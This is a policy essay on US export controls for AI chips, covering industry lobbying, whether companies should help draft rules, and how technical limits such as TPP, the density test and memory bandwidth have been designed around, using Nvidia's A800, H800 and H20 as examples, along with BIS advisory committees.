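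Export rules can both help and hurt large cloud companies. These companies buy huge numbers of chips, so they benefit when American buyers get priority. But they also run data centres abroad, and a broad rule can slow their expansion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the November 2026 rule increases scrutiny of third-party data centres abroad. But US-headquartered companies may be able to avoid the rule's special licence requirement in countries such as Malaysia, so Amazon or Microsoft could gain customers there from a local competitor that has to wait for a licence.

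Cloud companies often lobby through trade groups, which makes it harder for officials to tell what each company thinks. In a September 2026 letter, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, asked Congress to remove three export-control bills from the annual defence policy bill. These were the AI OVERWATCH Act; the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track their AI chips; and the MATCH Act, which would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. ITI said that its members were "aligned" against all three. But *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic, then a member, supported the bills and left the group over the letter.

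Anthropic has been the most consistent corporate supporter of tight controls. In its April 2025 submission to the Commerce Department on the Diffusion Rule, it argued that any changes should make the rule more effective at limiting China's access to advanced chips, and it proposed measures against smuggling. Anthropic's summary of the submission, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), describes the US lead in computing power as essential to security and prosperity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called H200 sales to China "crazy" in an interview (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). Anthropic may hold these views sincerely, but it competes with Chinese developers and has no chip sales to lose from tighter controls.

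OpenAI has similar commercial reasons to favour controls, but its position has become less clear. In March 2025, it told the administration that it supported "strict export controls" on China. That October, it wrote to the White House asking for looser export rules for work on testing AI safety, and the policy framework it proposed in June 2026 had a single line on strengthening controls, with no mention of China. Congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico that OpenAI had since stopped pressing for strict limits (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*). One possible reason is its financial ties to Nvidia, which completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026 and agreed in August to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of a data centre that OpenAI will lease. One lobbyist said instead that nobody wanted to challenge President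 Trump. Either reason would make OpenAI less likely to volunteer what it knows.

### The case for joint rule-writing

The argument for letting companies help write a rule has four premises:

1. A limit set without knowledge of the hardware will miss its target or do needless harm.
2. Companies have that knowledge.
3. Companies will share enough of it truthfully if officials involve them early.
4. The gain outweighs the delay, leaks and undue influence that come with involving them.

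The argument for drafting rules with companies depends on all four claims. The first two alone give governments a reason to ask companies for information, but not to draft rules with them.

### Limits set without knowledge of the hardware

The GAIN AI Act, which Congress considered in 2025, shows how a rule can go wrong. Its supporters wanted American buyers to get advanced chips ahead of foreign ones because demand exceeded supply, according to Mondaq. To export a chip, a seller would have had to certify that no American buyer was being kept waiting. SIA's president, Neuffer (2025), objected in a letter to congressional leaders that foundries make many chips to order, which takes a long time. The bill might have counted this normal production time as a "backlog", so a company could have failed the test without any shortage. He also warned that the bill covered chips for games consoles and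 would write outdated technical thresholds into law. SIA wanted to stop the bill, but lawmakers could check these points against the bill's text and the foundries' delivery times.

A sceptic could argue that the existing controls have worked even though officials wrote them with imperfect knowledge. Nvidia redesigned its products to stay within the October 2022 limits, yet Chinese developers still describe a shortage of computing power as a serious handicap. Pottinger cites Lin Junyang, a leading AI scientist at Alibaba, who told a conference at Tsinghua University in January 2026 that there was at most a 20 per cent chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years. Lin blamed the gap in computing power. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* similarly notes that leaders of DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba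 had acknowledged the effect of the controls.

Defenders of joint rule-writing can accept this and still argue that better-informed rules would have achieved the same effect at a lower cost. That is plausible, but governments can sometimes get the information they need without joint drafting. Asking a foundry a few questions would have been enough to reveal the backlog problem in the GAIN AI Act.

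Officials may need to understand AI software as well as chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that AI progress depends less and less on computing power, because developers keep finding more efficient algorithms and model designs. If so, even a perfectly drafted chip limit would slow China less than officials hope. They would need to ask AI developers how far better software can make up for slower chips, because chip designers can only partly answer that.

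### What companies know and what they only predict

Companies are the best source on their own unreleased products, production plans and costs, but outsiders can learn a lot from public information. Pottinger quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who found that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and forecast that the gap would grow to seventeen times by 2027. McGuire could make that forecast without consulting Huawei because the company had published its roadmap. Officials writing a limit that has to last for several years can't always wait for chip designers to publish their plans.

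Companies have less of an advantage when predicting what a foreign government or competitor will do. Huang told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, then revised this to say China was "nanoseconds behind". He was talking about AI as a whole, though Pottinger treats the remark as a false claim about China's chip industry. A month later, in CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), Huang said the United States was "generations ahead" in chips but behind in energy and in how fast it builds data centres.

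The two men therefore agree about who has the better chips today but disagree about what China would do if it could buy more of Nvidia's. Huang argues that leaving the Chinese market pushes Chinese companies to build a complete alternative and export it. Pottinger replies that China intends to replace Nvidia anyway, and quotes Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said that imports would not weaken China's determination to develop its own technology. Wei had reasons to sound determined, so his statement isn't conclusive. But Nvidia's engineering knowledge isn't enough to answer the question either, so officials should treat its forecasts as one opinion among several.

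### Whether companies will be candid

Early involvement gives a company a reason to share information. While officials are still drafting a rule, a chip designer may get a measurement changed by explaining why it would catch the wrong products. Once they have settled the text, the designer has more reason to attack the whole rule. When BIS released the Diffusion Rule, SIA (2025) complained that the government had acted "without any meaningful input from industry" and offered to work with officials on another approach. No one can know what its members would have revealed if BIS had asked them sooner.

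A company can also mislead officials without saying anything false. At CSIS, Huang said that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30 per cent, so China would soon catch up. Suppose a Chinese chipmaker produces 4 per cent as much AI computing power as its American rival, the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei and Nvidia in 2026. If its output doubles each year while the rival's grows by 25 per cent, it will catch up in about seven years. But if the rival's output grows 2.6-fold each year, as the world's raw AI computing capacity recently did, the Chinese company will fall further behind. Huang was talking about whole industries, not only AI chips, so his figures could be accurate and still mislead an official about AI chips.

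Officials can reduce this problem by questioning companies with opposing interests. Nvidia and Anthropic, for example, each have a motive to point out the other's errors. They clashed publicly over the Diffusion Rule in 2025 (TechRepublic, *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling… Oh My! Read NVIDIA's Criticism of Anthropic*). This method works less well when a potential critic stays silent. One congressional aide said OpenAI's retreat into silence was helping Nvidia.

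Confidentiality makes this harder. Neuffer objected that the GAIN AI Act would force companies to publish information about prices and customers, which could also raise antitrust problems. Companies will probably tell BIS more in private, but then their competitors can't correct them. Officials can partly solve this by meeting companies separately and asking each about the disputed technical point without revealing whose product it concerns.

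Officials can also ask companies for testable claims. SIA (2026) opposed the Chip Security Act because it would require "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. An official can ask which mechanism would fail, on which chip and why, and then have an independent engineer examine the answer. Officials can write rules jointly with companies that aren't candid about everything, as long as the officials can check the answers that matter most to the rule.

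### Delay, leaks and undue influence

The risks of involving companies early depend on what they could do with the information they get. If officials discuss a tighter limit for months, buyers who hear of it can stockpile chips. A designer that learns the planned threshold can start work on a product just below it before its competitors know about the threshold. These risks are much smaller when officials and companies discuss how to measure a chip's area or what format to use for shipping records.

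Undue influence is harder to contain, because it can also come from outside the company. A company that helps to write export rules is an obvious target for any government that wants to weaken them. Such a government could, for example, recruit someone close to an executive to influence the company's position on chip sales.

Leaving companies out has drawbacks too. Earlier talks with them might have helped the Diffusion Rule survive, although the change of president probably did more to end it. Public pressure can also leave little time for talks. BIS released its remote-access rule the week after Huang resigned, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reported that his departure had increased concerns about Chinese access to rented chips.

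The fourth premise therefore holds for some parts of a rule but not others. Officials have good reason to work out test methods and reporting procedures with companies, but much less reason to share the planned threshold or the list of restricted countries. Advance knowledge of those is worth a lot of money, and the decisions are political anyway.

### When each degree is the better choice

Asking companies for facts is best when a tighter rule is urgent or when knowledge of the government's plans would help people evade it. Officials can hide their intentions by asking about a range of possibilities. For example, they could ask each chip designer how its products score on five measurements without saying which one they intend to use. This works only if officials already know enough to ask the right questions.

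Asking for public comments is more useful when a rule affects many companies that officials can't identify in advance, such as small distributors and cloud businesses. It also lets researchers, such as those at IAPS, contribute. Officials have little reason to skip it when they are loosening a rule.

Joint rule-writing makes most sense when a rule requires something companies have yet to build. In June 2026, Huizenga (2026) proposed a House amendment that would have the Commerce Department assess security mechanisms for detecting whether someone had illegally diverted or accessed a chip. The proposal included "robust consultation with the public" and incentives for adoption across the industry. The government would set the aim, and companies could help work out which mechanisms were practical. Chip designers should not be the only participants, because they would pay for the mechanism and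 might exaggerate how hard it would be to build. Server makers, cloud operators and independent engineers would each notice different problems.

Joint work also requires enough officials with the technical training to challenge what companies tell them. In a September 2025 letter opposing the GAIN AI Act, ITI (2025) warned that the bill would strain BIS's "limited resources". If the bureau can't spare engineers for the talks, company staff will make choices that officials don't fully understand. In that case, the bureau would do better to ask narrower questions and write a simpler rule.

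Governments can reasonably let industry set a standard when failure would do little harm, would be easy to see and reverse, and would mostly hurt the companies themselves. One example is a common format for chip serial numbers. A limit on Chinese customers doesn't meet these conditions, because a cloud company earns money from each additional customer and outsiders may not notice a breach until someone has already trained a model on the chips.

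A single rule can combine several of these approaches. Under the November 2026 remote-access rule, the government has to decide how much computing power Chinese companies may rent abroad. Cloud operators could help BIS work out how an exporter should verify a data centre's tenants. Small operators that nobody consulted can still explain during the comment period where the procedure would fail.

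## Setting technical limits that hold up against redesign

Officials need engineers' help most when setting a chip rule's technical limit, but this is also where chip designers have the most reason to withhold some of that help. Officials must choose what to measure and the level at which an export needs a licence. Once BIS publishes both, a designer can build a product that falls just short of that level. Nvidia did this after the 2022 and 2023 chip rules, and both times BIS later decided that the new products were too useful to Chinese AI developers.

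### Choosing what to measure

Choosing a technical limit starts with the use that the government wants to prevent. In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security was worried about China's plans for AI and the very large supercomputers China was building. Engineers can't directly measure a chip's usefulness for military AI, so officials need a measurable proxy.

An export limit should use a measure that tracks a chip's usefulness closely, so that a designer can't lower the score without making the chip worse at AI work. Exporters also need to be able to calculate the measure before a sale. These aims conflict. Peak arithmetic speed is easy to look up, but it only partly determines how fast a model runs. The time a chip takes to train a standard model would reflect its usefulness better, but that time also depends on the software, and a company that wanted a poor score could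 use poor software.

Even peak speed needs a careful definition. The 2022 rule multiplied trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. A commenter told BIS that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. Datasheets can also mislead, because many AI chips can skip some of the zeros in their data, which doubles the advertised speed. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with this feature and half that without it. TPP uses the lower figure, so an H100 scores about 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. An official who used the higher figure would get double the correct score.

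Companies helped to fix the definition. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported receiving 43 comments on the 2022 controls, covering 78 topics. One commenter feared that the wording about "bit-manipulation operations" could cover network router parts, which BIS had not intended. BIS worked on the replacement, TPP, with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, through which it consults industry. They considered writing a guide to the old calculation but decided a simpler calculation would be better.

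Companies have little reason to mislead officials about this kind of question, because every exporter has to use the formula and an ambiguous one exposes them all to penalties. Companies have more at stake in which products the limit covers. For example, the exemption for less powerful chips that aren't meant for data centres is mainly there to spare gaming hardware. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), a submission from researchers at the Center for a New American Security, called telling these chips apart from data-centre chips "to some extent intractable". Developers can train specialised models, for tasks such as image classification or predicting protein sequences, on tens to hundreds of advanced chips, and gaming chips can do some of the same work fairly cheaply. A better formula would not remove that overlap, so officials have to decide how much of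 it to accept.

### How Nvidia stayed within the 2022 limits

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if its speed score, which for Nvidia's chips equals TPP, was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had a link of exactly 600 GB/s, so BIS evidently set both thresholds with that chip in mind.

These are the approximate figures for the main chips, from Nvidia's specifications:

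| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 |

The rule included a link test because large models don't fit on one chip. Developers divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips, which exchange results at every step of training. But a chip needed a licence only if it reached the thresholds for both arithmetic speed and link speed, so Nvidia had to lower only one. It kept the A100's arithmetic speed, cut the link to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same to the H100. The resulting H800 scored more than three times the rule's threshold for arithmetic speed.

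Slowing the link between chips slows training by a smaller proportion. Suppose one training step takes an H100 80 milliseconds of arithmetic and 20 of communication. With a 400 GB/s link, the communication takes 45 milliseconds, and the step takes 125 instead of 100. If programmers can make the chips communicate while they calculate, the step takes 80 milliseconds with either link. DeepSeek said that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months, and CSIS reports that its R1 model was also trained on H800s. By October 2023, BIS had concluded that chips its first limits didn't cover could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

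Consultation might have prevented this. A careful reader of the draft would have seen that a designer could escape the rule by changing only the link, but estimating how little that would slow down training took experience that AI developers had and most officials did not. BIS consulted its technical advisory committees before the 2022 rule, but said that national security required it to act quickly. It did not say whether anyone warned it about the link.

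Nvidia had good commercial reasons not to point out the gap in the rule. According to IFP, Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023 and could sell it until 23 October, when the government told the company to stop immediately. A rival designer such as AMD could have used the same gap, so it also had little reason to speak up. American AI developers were better placed to be frank, since they knew how link speed affected training and they competed with the H800's buyers.

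Officials could also have asked designers how fast a chip they could sell in China under these limits. A company might refuse to answer or give too low a figure. But if an independent engineer gave a much higher figure, officials would know that something was wrong with either the answer or the limit.

### The density test and the H20

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link test. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a data-centre chip under control, so the A800 and H800 could no longer be legally sold without a licence. BIS itself seems to have been confused by the change, because it told one commenter that it was keeping the link test, which does not appear in the new control text.

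BIS also added a performance density test to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explained. Eight chips, each with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres, would have about the same total TPP as an H100, yet each is far below 4,800. Each has a density of 6.7, however, so the new test covers it. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 still fall outside the test at any density, and ten chips at 1,590 would also match an H100. Whether anyone would build them depends on how much communication between the chips would slow them down and how much the extra packaging would cost. Chip designers and packaging companies can estimate both much better than officials can.

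Nvidia found an easier way to avoid the limits with its H20. The chip performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 148 trillion on 16-bit numbers, and either figure gives a TPP of 2,368. One part of the lower control tier, 3A090.b, starts at a TPP of 2,400, so the H20 was 32 points, or 1.3 per cent, below that threshold. The other part starts at a TPP of 1,600 but applies only if the density is at least 3.2. The H20's density is 2.9 because it uses the H100's large die, about 814 square millimetres, with much of its computing capacity disabled.

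Nvidia could pass the density test this way because the formula divides by the area of the whole die, including circuits that the maker has switched off. A chip with the same speed and a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have failed. BIS wrote the test to catch small, efficient chips, but Nvidia passed it with a large, deliberately inefficient one. Any chip designer would have known that makers routinely disable parts of a die, often to salvage defective dies.

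The H20 had only 15 per cent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), which made it a poor chip for conventional training. But it had the same 900 GB/s interconnect as the H100 and more memory bandwidth. The export rules had stopped limiting interconnect speed by then, and they had never limited memory bandwidth.

### Why memory bandwidth matters for running models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. At 4,000 GB/s, an H20 can read them all in 17.5 milliseconds, which allows about 57 tokens per second. An H100, at 3,350 GB/s, takes about 21 milliseconds, which allows about 48 tokens per second.

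Arithmetic speed hardly matters in this example. Each token requires about 140 billion operations, which the H20 can do in half a millisecond. Its arithmetic circuits would be idle about 97 per cent of the time, and the H100's would be idle for even longer. The H20 is 19 per cent faster in this calculation, close to the 20 per cent advantage that IFP cites from SemiAnalysis.

That advantage depends on how the operator uses the chip. An operator can serve many customers together and read the parameters once for all of them, so the reading time stays the same while the arithmetic grows with every request. In this simplified case, the H100 overtakes the H20 at around 44 simultaneous requests. Long conversations shift the comparison back toward the H20, because the chip also has to read a separate record of each one. Cloud operators know their mix of requests, so they could tell officials which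 chip would be more useful in practice.

Running models had also become more important to developing them. IFP points out that developers use models to generate training data and that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, requires it to produce huge numbers of answers. Newer models also use more computing power to reason before they reply. A limit based on what training needed in 2022 therefore measured less and less of what Chinese developers could do with a chip.

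Nvidia had no more reason to point this out than it had with the H800, but this time officials didn't need Nvidia to tell them. SemiAnalysis published its comparison of the two chips on 9 November 2023, eight days before the new limits took effect and more than a month before the deadline for comments. The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025. Nvidia made at least a million of them in 2024, and by early April 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered another $16 billion worth, or about 1.3 million chips. In December 2024 BIS began to control high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but it still did not control the same memory if it was already mounted on a chip such as the H20.

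Better consultation would have done little to shorten the 17-month delay, since the facts were public. IFP recommended a technical team within the government to follow AI research and forecast which chips were becoming important. Such a team would also know enough to notice when a company's explanation left something out.

IFP proposed two ways to close the gap in the rules. BIS could restrict any data-centre chip with controlled high-bandwidth memory attached, which would be simple because the definitions already exist. Or it could set a limit on memory bandwidth and adjust it as chips improved. Shortly after IFP published these proposals, Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted the H20 through an "is informed" letter, citing the rules on supercomputers.

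Those rules use another measurement, defining a supercomputer as a system that can reach at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach the 32-bit level, based on the chip's speed of 74 teraflops (trillion calculations per second) in a format called TF32, which stores each number in 32 bits but multiplies with only 19 of them. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H20 reaches 44 teraflops, so about 4,550 chips would be needed.

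The choice of format would matter much more to a company with 3,000 H20s than it did for orders of 1.3 million, which were enough for about 490 supercomputers by one count and 290 by the other. IFP also noted that the definition leaves open whether cooling equipment counts towards the volume. Engineers could have helped BIS settle both points in advance.

### Counting chips across data centres

The November 2026 rule on remote access applies its limit of 12 million TPP to all the computing that a data centre supplies to restricted customers. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes about 758 of them to pass the limit, which would fill 95 servers of eight chips. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so it takes 334 chips, or 42 servers.

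As chips get faster, fewer of them fit under the same limit. Officials may want this, since each newer chip does more work. But the rule will also reach smaller and smaller customers unless BIS raises the limit.

A customer that stays below that level can still train a large model. IFP cites an estimate that training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large took 3.5 × 10²⁴ calculations. A customer renting 757 H100s and running them at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed could do that many in about four and a half months. TPP measures how fast chips can work, so a limit on it slows a developer without capping the total computing it can use. A limit on total calculations would set that cap, but cloud operators would have to keep a running count for each customer.

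BIS anticipated that operators might spread customers over several sites. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts "linked data centers" together, defining them as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that rents 300 H100s to Chinese-owned companies at each of three sites supplies 4.7 million TPP per site, well below the limit. If the sites count as linked, the total is 14.2 million TPP, which exceeds it.

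Here operators could redesign their networks. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. An operator that did so might reduce its total without turning away any customers. Most cloud companies connect their sites in some way, so officials will have to decide whether a shared login system or a nightly backup makes two sites a "unified whole". Network engineers could suggest a measurable test, such as whether the connection is fast enough to train one model across both sites. Cloud companies would prefer a test that counts their own sites as separate, so BIS should also ask AI developers what speed they would need.

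The definition does not appear to cover a customer that divides its work between unconnected operators. If a Chinese company rented 400 H100s from each of two such operators, it would have 12.7 million TPP, but neither rental would exceed the limit on its own, and only someone who could see both contracts would know the total.

### The limits for H200-class chips

Designers could escape the 2022 rule by getting a chip below one of two levels. The January 2026 policy on sales to China avoided this weakness by requiring a chip to be below both of its limits, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s, to be eligible for case-by-case review.

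The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is well within both limits. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above that chip's TPP. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

The policy's sales conditions may discourage redesign more than its technical limits do. A chip must have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the policy in January 2026. A new chip made for the Chinese market, as the H20 was, would fail this condition. Its quota would also be zero, because the policy ties the quota for China to American sales. The drawback is that even a weaker chip released later would not qualify until BIS updated the policy.

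BIS also requires applicants to report features it does not limit, including the speed of the chip's links to other chips, its memory capacity and its peak power use. Applicants must also explain any change in the specifications since the product's launch. If designers start to improve a feature that has no limit, as happened with the H20's memory, officials should be able to see it in the applications.

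### The earlier limits on computers

The United States had similar trouble with its controls on ordinary computers. In the 1990s, it measured a computer's performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1998, exporters had to notify the government before they sold a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China. Commercial processors improved so quickly that the government had raised the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS by early 2002.

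American computer makers lobbied for these increases through the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, arguing that the measure no longer made sense. They stood to gain sales, but GAO, which had no financial stake, was just as critical. It concluded in 2000 that MTOPS was out of date and that a country could get around the controls by linking many permitted computers together.

In 2006, BIS switched to adjusted peak performance. This measure multiplies the speed of each of a computer's processors on 64-bit numbers by a weight (0.9 for vector processors, which work on whole rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for others) and adds up the results. The first threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops. By the time companies commented on the October 2022 rule, it was 29, and one of them expected it to rise to 70.

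The new measure suited the simulations that weapons designers run, which need very precise numbers. It was a poor guide to AI chips, which mostly calculate with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Industry had been right about the flaws in MTOPS, but the replacement also became outdated once people found a new use for the hardware. Replacing MTOPS also took years after the first serious criticism, and in that time officials kept raising a threshold they had good reason to distrust.

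The issue GAO raised about linked computers recurred with AI chips. Adjusted peak performance counts all the processors in a machine, but in 2022 BIS returned to judging chips one at a time. The density test partly addressed buyers who combine smaller chips, and in November 2026 BIS went back to counting those chips together.

### Alternatives to a fixed line

Officials can also ask companies to notify them before exporting a chip close to the limit. BIS did this in 2023 with its 25-day notification procedure, a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). It covered data-centre chips in the lower tier, 3A090.b, and consumer chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. An exporter with a written purchase order from China had to notify BIS before the first shipment. Sales to military users did not qualify.

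A notice lets officials examine a new product while they can still block its export, and the company gets an answer faster than it would with a full licence application. But rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal by Tao Burga of IFP, calls the process cumbersome for officials and companies because companies had to repeat it. One notice could cover several shipments under the same purchase order, but a popular chip might have hundreds of buyers.

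The H20 also fell below NAC's lower limit, so Nvidia didn't have to notify BIS about the chip that BIS most needed to hear about. A notice burdens a company much less than a licence does, so officials can require one for a wider range of products. The requirement would have covered the H20 if it had started at a TPP of 1,600 regardless of density.

A presumption puts the burden of proof on the company that has the figures. BIS adopted one for foundries in January 2025, after Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced dies from TSMC. A foundry must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre processor unless BIS has approved or authorised the chip's designer, or the manufacturer can show otherwise. One way to do so was to confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, which a foundry can estimate from the die without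 trusting the customer. In November 2026, BIS restricted the ways to overcome the presumption, based on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered.

This approach works well when a customer might lie about what a chip is for, but it burdens small, honest designers, who have to prove that an ordinary product is harmless before anyone will make it. Engineers can help by suggesting evidence that is easy for those designers to supply but hard for a front company to fake.

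Scheduled revisions address limits that become outdated. In 2023, BIS promised to review its chip controls regularly but set no dates. A review six months after the 2023 limits took effect would have come in May 2024, before Nvidia had sold most of that year's H20s. The foundry rule did schedule changes to one limit, raising the number of transistors allowed in chips without high-bandwidth memory to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

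BIS could safely publish those numbers years ahead because they loosened the rule, and nobody gains by rushing to buy before a rule loosens. Advance notice of a tighter rule, however, gives buyers a reason to stockpile. IFP notes that plans to control high-bandwidth memory leaked almost six months before BIS acted in December 2024, and that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. For a limit that may get stricter, officials could announce when they will review it and what they are trying to prevent, but not the new level.

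Lighter rules for chips with security features would give designers a reason to redesign chips in ways the government wants. An exception in the Diffusion Rule would have let each company in many countries import chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. Burga proposed cutting this to 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, in countries with a high risk of smuggling, but keeping the higher allowance for chips with approved security features. One such feature estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a signal from a nearby server. Another would slow the chip down if someone moved it to a forbidden country.

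BIS has since repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, so the proposal would need a new legal basis. But the idea has worked elsewhere. In 2016, BIS exempted sensitive data from some export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard, and the major American cloud providers now offer services that meet that standard. Encryption was already a mature technology by then, but some of the chip features would take years to develop, so Burga would have BIS set the security goals and let companies choose how to meet them.

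Burga would not extend the lighter treatment to China, because a government with physical access to the chips might defeat the security features. The approach would have done nothing about the H20, so it is better suited to countries where the main risk is resale. It also relies heavily on evidence from the companies. Burga would make them prove that their features work, for example by paying independent testers to attack them, because BIS lacks the staff and money to do all the testing itself. BIS would still need engineers who could tell whether the testers had tried hard enough.

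## Consulting companies before and after a rule is published

By November 2026, BIS's website no longer listed the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC), the group of industry and government members that had helped BIS develop TPP. An official who wants people with hardware experience to test a draft rule now has fewer ways to reach them than in 2023.

### Standing advisory committees

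Technical advisory committees advise BIS on what its controls should measure and how they work in practice. The Commerce Secretary appoints the members. They must be US citizens, are unpaid and can serve up to four years in a row. BIS chooses the industry members from companies whose products it controls or may control. Each committee should meet about four times a year.

Most of the useful discussion happens in private. The law lets BIS close a session to protect trade secrets or to keep early disclosure from undermining a planned rule. The Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC) meeting on 2 June 2026 was scheduled to have 15 minutes for the public and up to six and a half hours of closed session (Federal Register, 2026). Companies without a seat on the committee could submit confidential information for members to use in the closed session. But some members may work for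 competitors, so a company might reasonably hold back its best evidence even though members have to keep it secret.

The committees were much less active after the summer of 2025. BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page for that year listed six committees and their meetings. ISTAC, which covered electronics and computers, met in April and August. BIS then cancelled all seven committee meetings planned for after 10 September. A government shutdown in October and early November probably explains some of these cancellations, but not the one in December.

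In November 2026, BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page listed only ETTAC and a new committee on deregulation and simplification, with no upcoming meetings. In August, the new committee's own page, BIS's *Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee (DASTAC)*, still had "Coming soon" in place of members' names. ETTAC is therefore the only committee that clearly had work to do in 2026. Its charter, which BIS (2026) issued in August under the emerging-technology section of ECRA, allows up to 50 members. But ETTAC's main job is to find technologies that BIS may need to control, and BIS has controlled AI chips since 2022.

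BIS also cut back the open sessions, where it had heard from people it had not thought to appoint. One former official recalled two freight forwarders who dialled in with helpful recommendations, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025). The sessions could last for hours until June 2025, when a BIS employee told the audience at one about a planned rule on subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List. By mid-September, the five most recent sessions had each lasted less than a minute, including one of 36 seconds, and BIS had muted everyone on the line.

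BIS issued the rule on subsidiaries at the end of September, and it took effect on one day's notice. Timura and Toussaint (2026) report in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that the checks it required fell especially hard on small and medium-sized companies. There was a case for secrecy, since the rule applied to companies at least half-owned by listed parties, and a Chinese parent with enough warning could have sold part of its stake to avoid the rule. But BIS could have kept the release date secret and still discussed with companies how a small exporter should look up a foreign company's owners.

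Open sessions had their own weaknesses. Felice Laird, a compliance consultant who had spoken at them, told Export Compliance Daily that senior BIS leaders rarely came and that it was unclear whether the bureau acted on what it heard. In June 2025, she asked BIS to replace the Diffusion Rule or formally revoke it, but she never got an answer.

The *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Michael McCaul introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026, would require a committee on computing, including semiconductors and AI. The committee would have to meet at least every 120 days and send its minutes to Congress. National security experts, industry specialists and academics would each hold a third of the seats, and every member would sign a non-disclosure agreement. Industry would have less influence than on a committee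 made up mainly of exporters, and the academics could challenge companies' technical claims at meetings.

### The President's Export Council subcommittee

The Commerce Department also had a more senior group for policy questions, the President's Export Council Subcommittee on Export Administration (PECSEA). It dates from 1976, according to WorldECR's *BIS announces revival of PECSEA, the presidential advisory body on export controls* (2024). In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) re-established it to advise the Secretary on export law, including how to protect both national security and American technology leadership. The department asked for nominations within a month. More than a year later, SIA was still asking the department to revive the subcommittee, Export Compliance Daily reported.

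The President's Export Council, PECSEA's parent body, then ended. The president renews such bodies every two years, and he left the council out of the most recent renewal, the White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). PECSEA was a subcommittee of the council, so it presumably ended too. *Trump elects not to retain the President's Export Council* (Dupont, 2025) reports that the council's members had traditionally included senior executives from companies such as Ford and Disney. Executives at that level can tell a Secretary how a rule would affect investment and sales, but few could have warned BIS about the H20's memory bandwidth.

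### Requests for information and talks on a draft

Before drafting a rule, officials can publish a list of questions for anyone to answer. BIS did this in November 2018, when it asked which emerging technologies it should control and named 14 broad categories, including AI and microprocessors. Respondents had less than two months to reply. According to GAO, their answers informed BIS's work on chips, but that work began only in spring 2022, more than three years later. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, so the answers could not have covered it.

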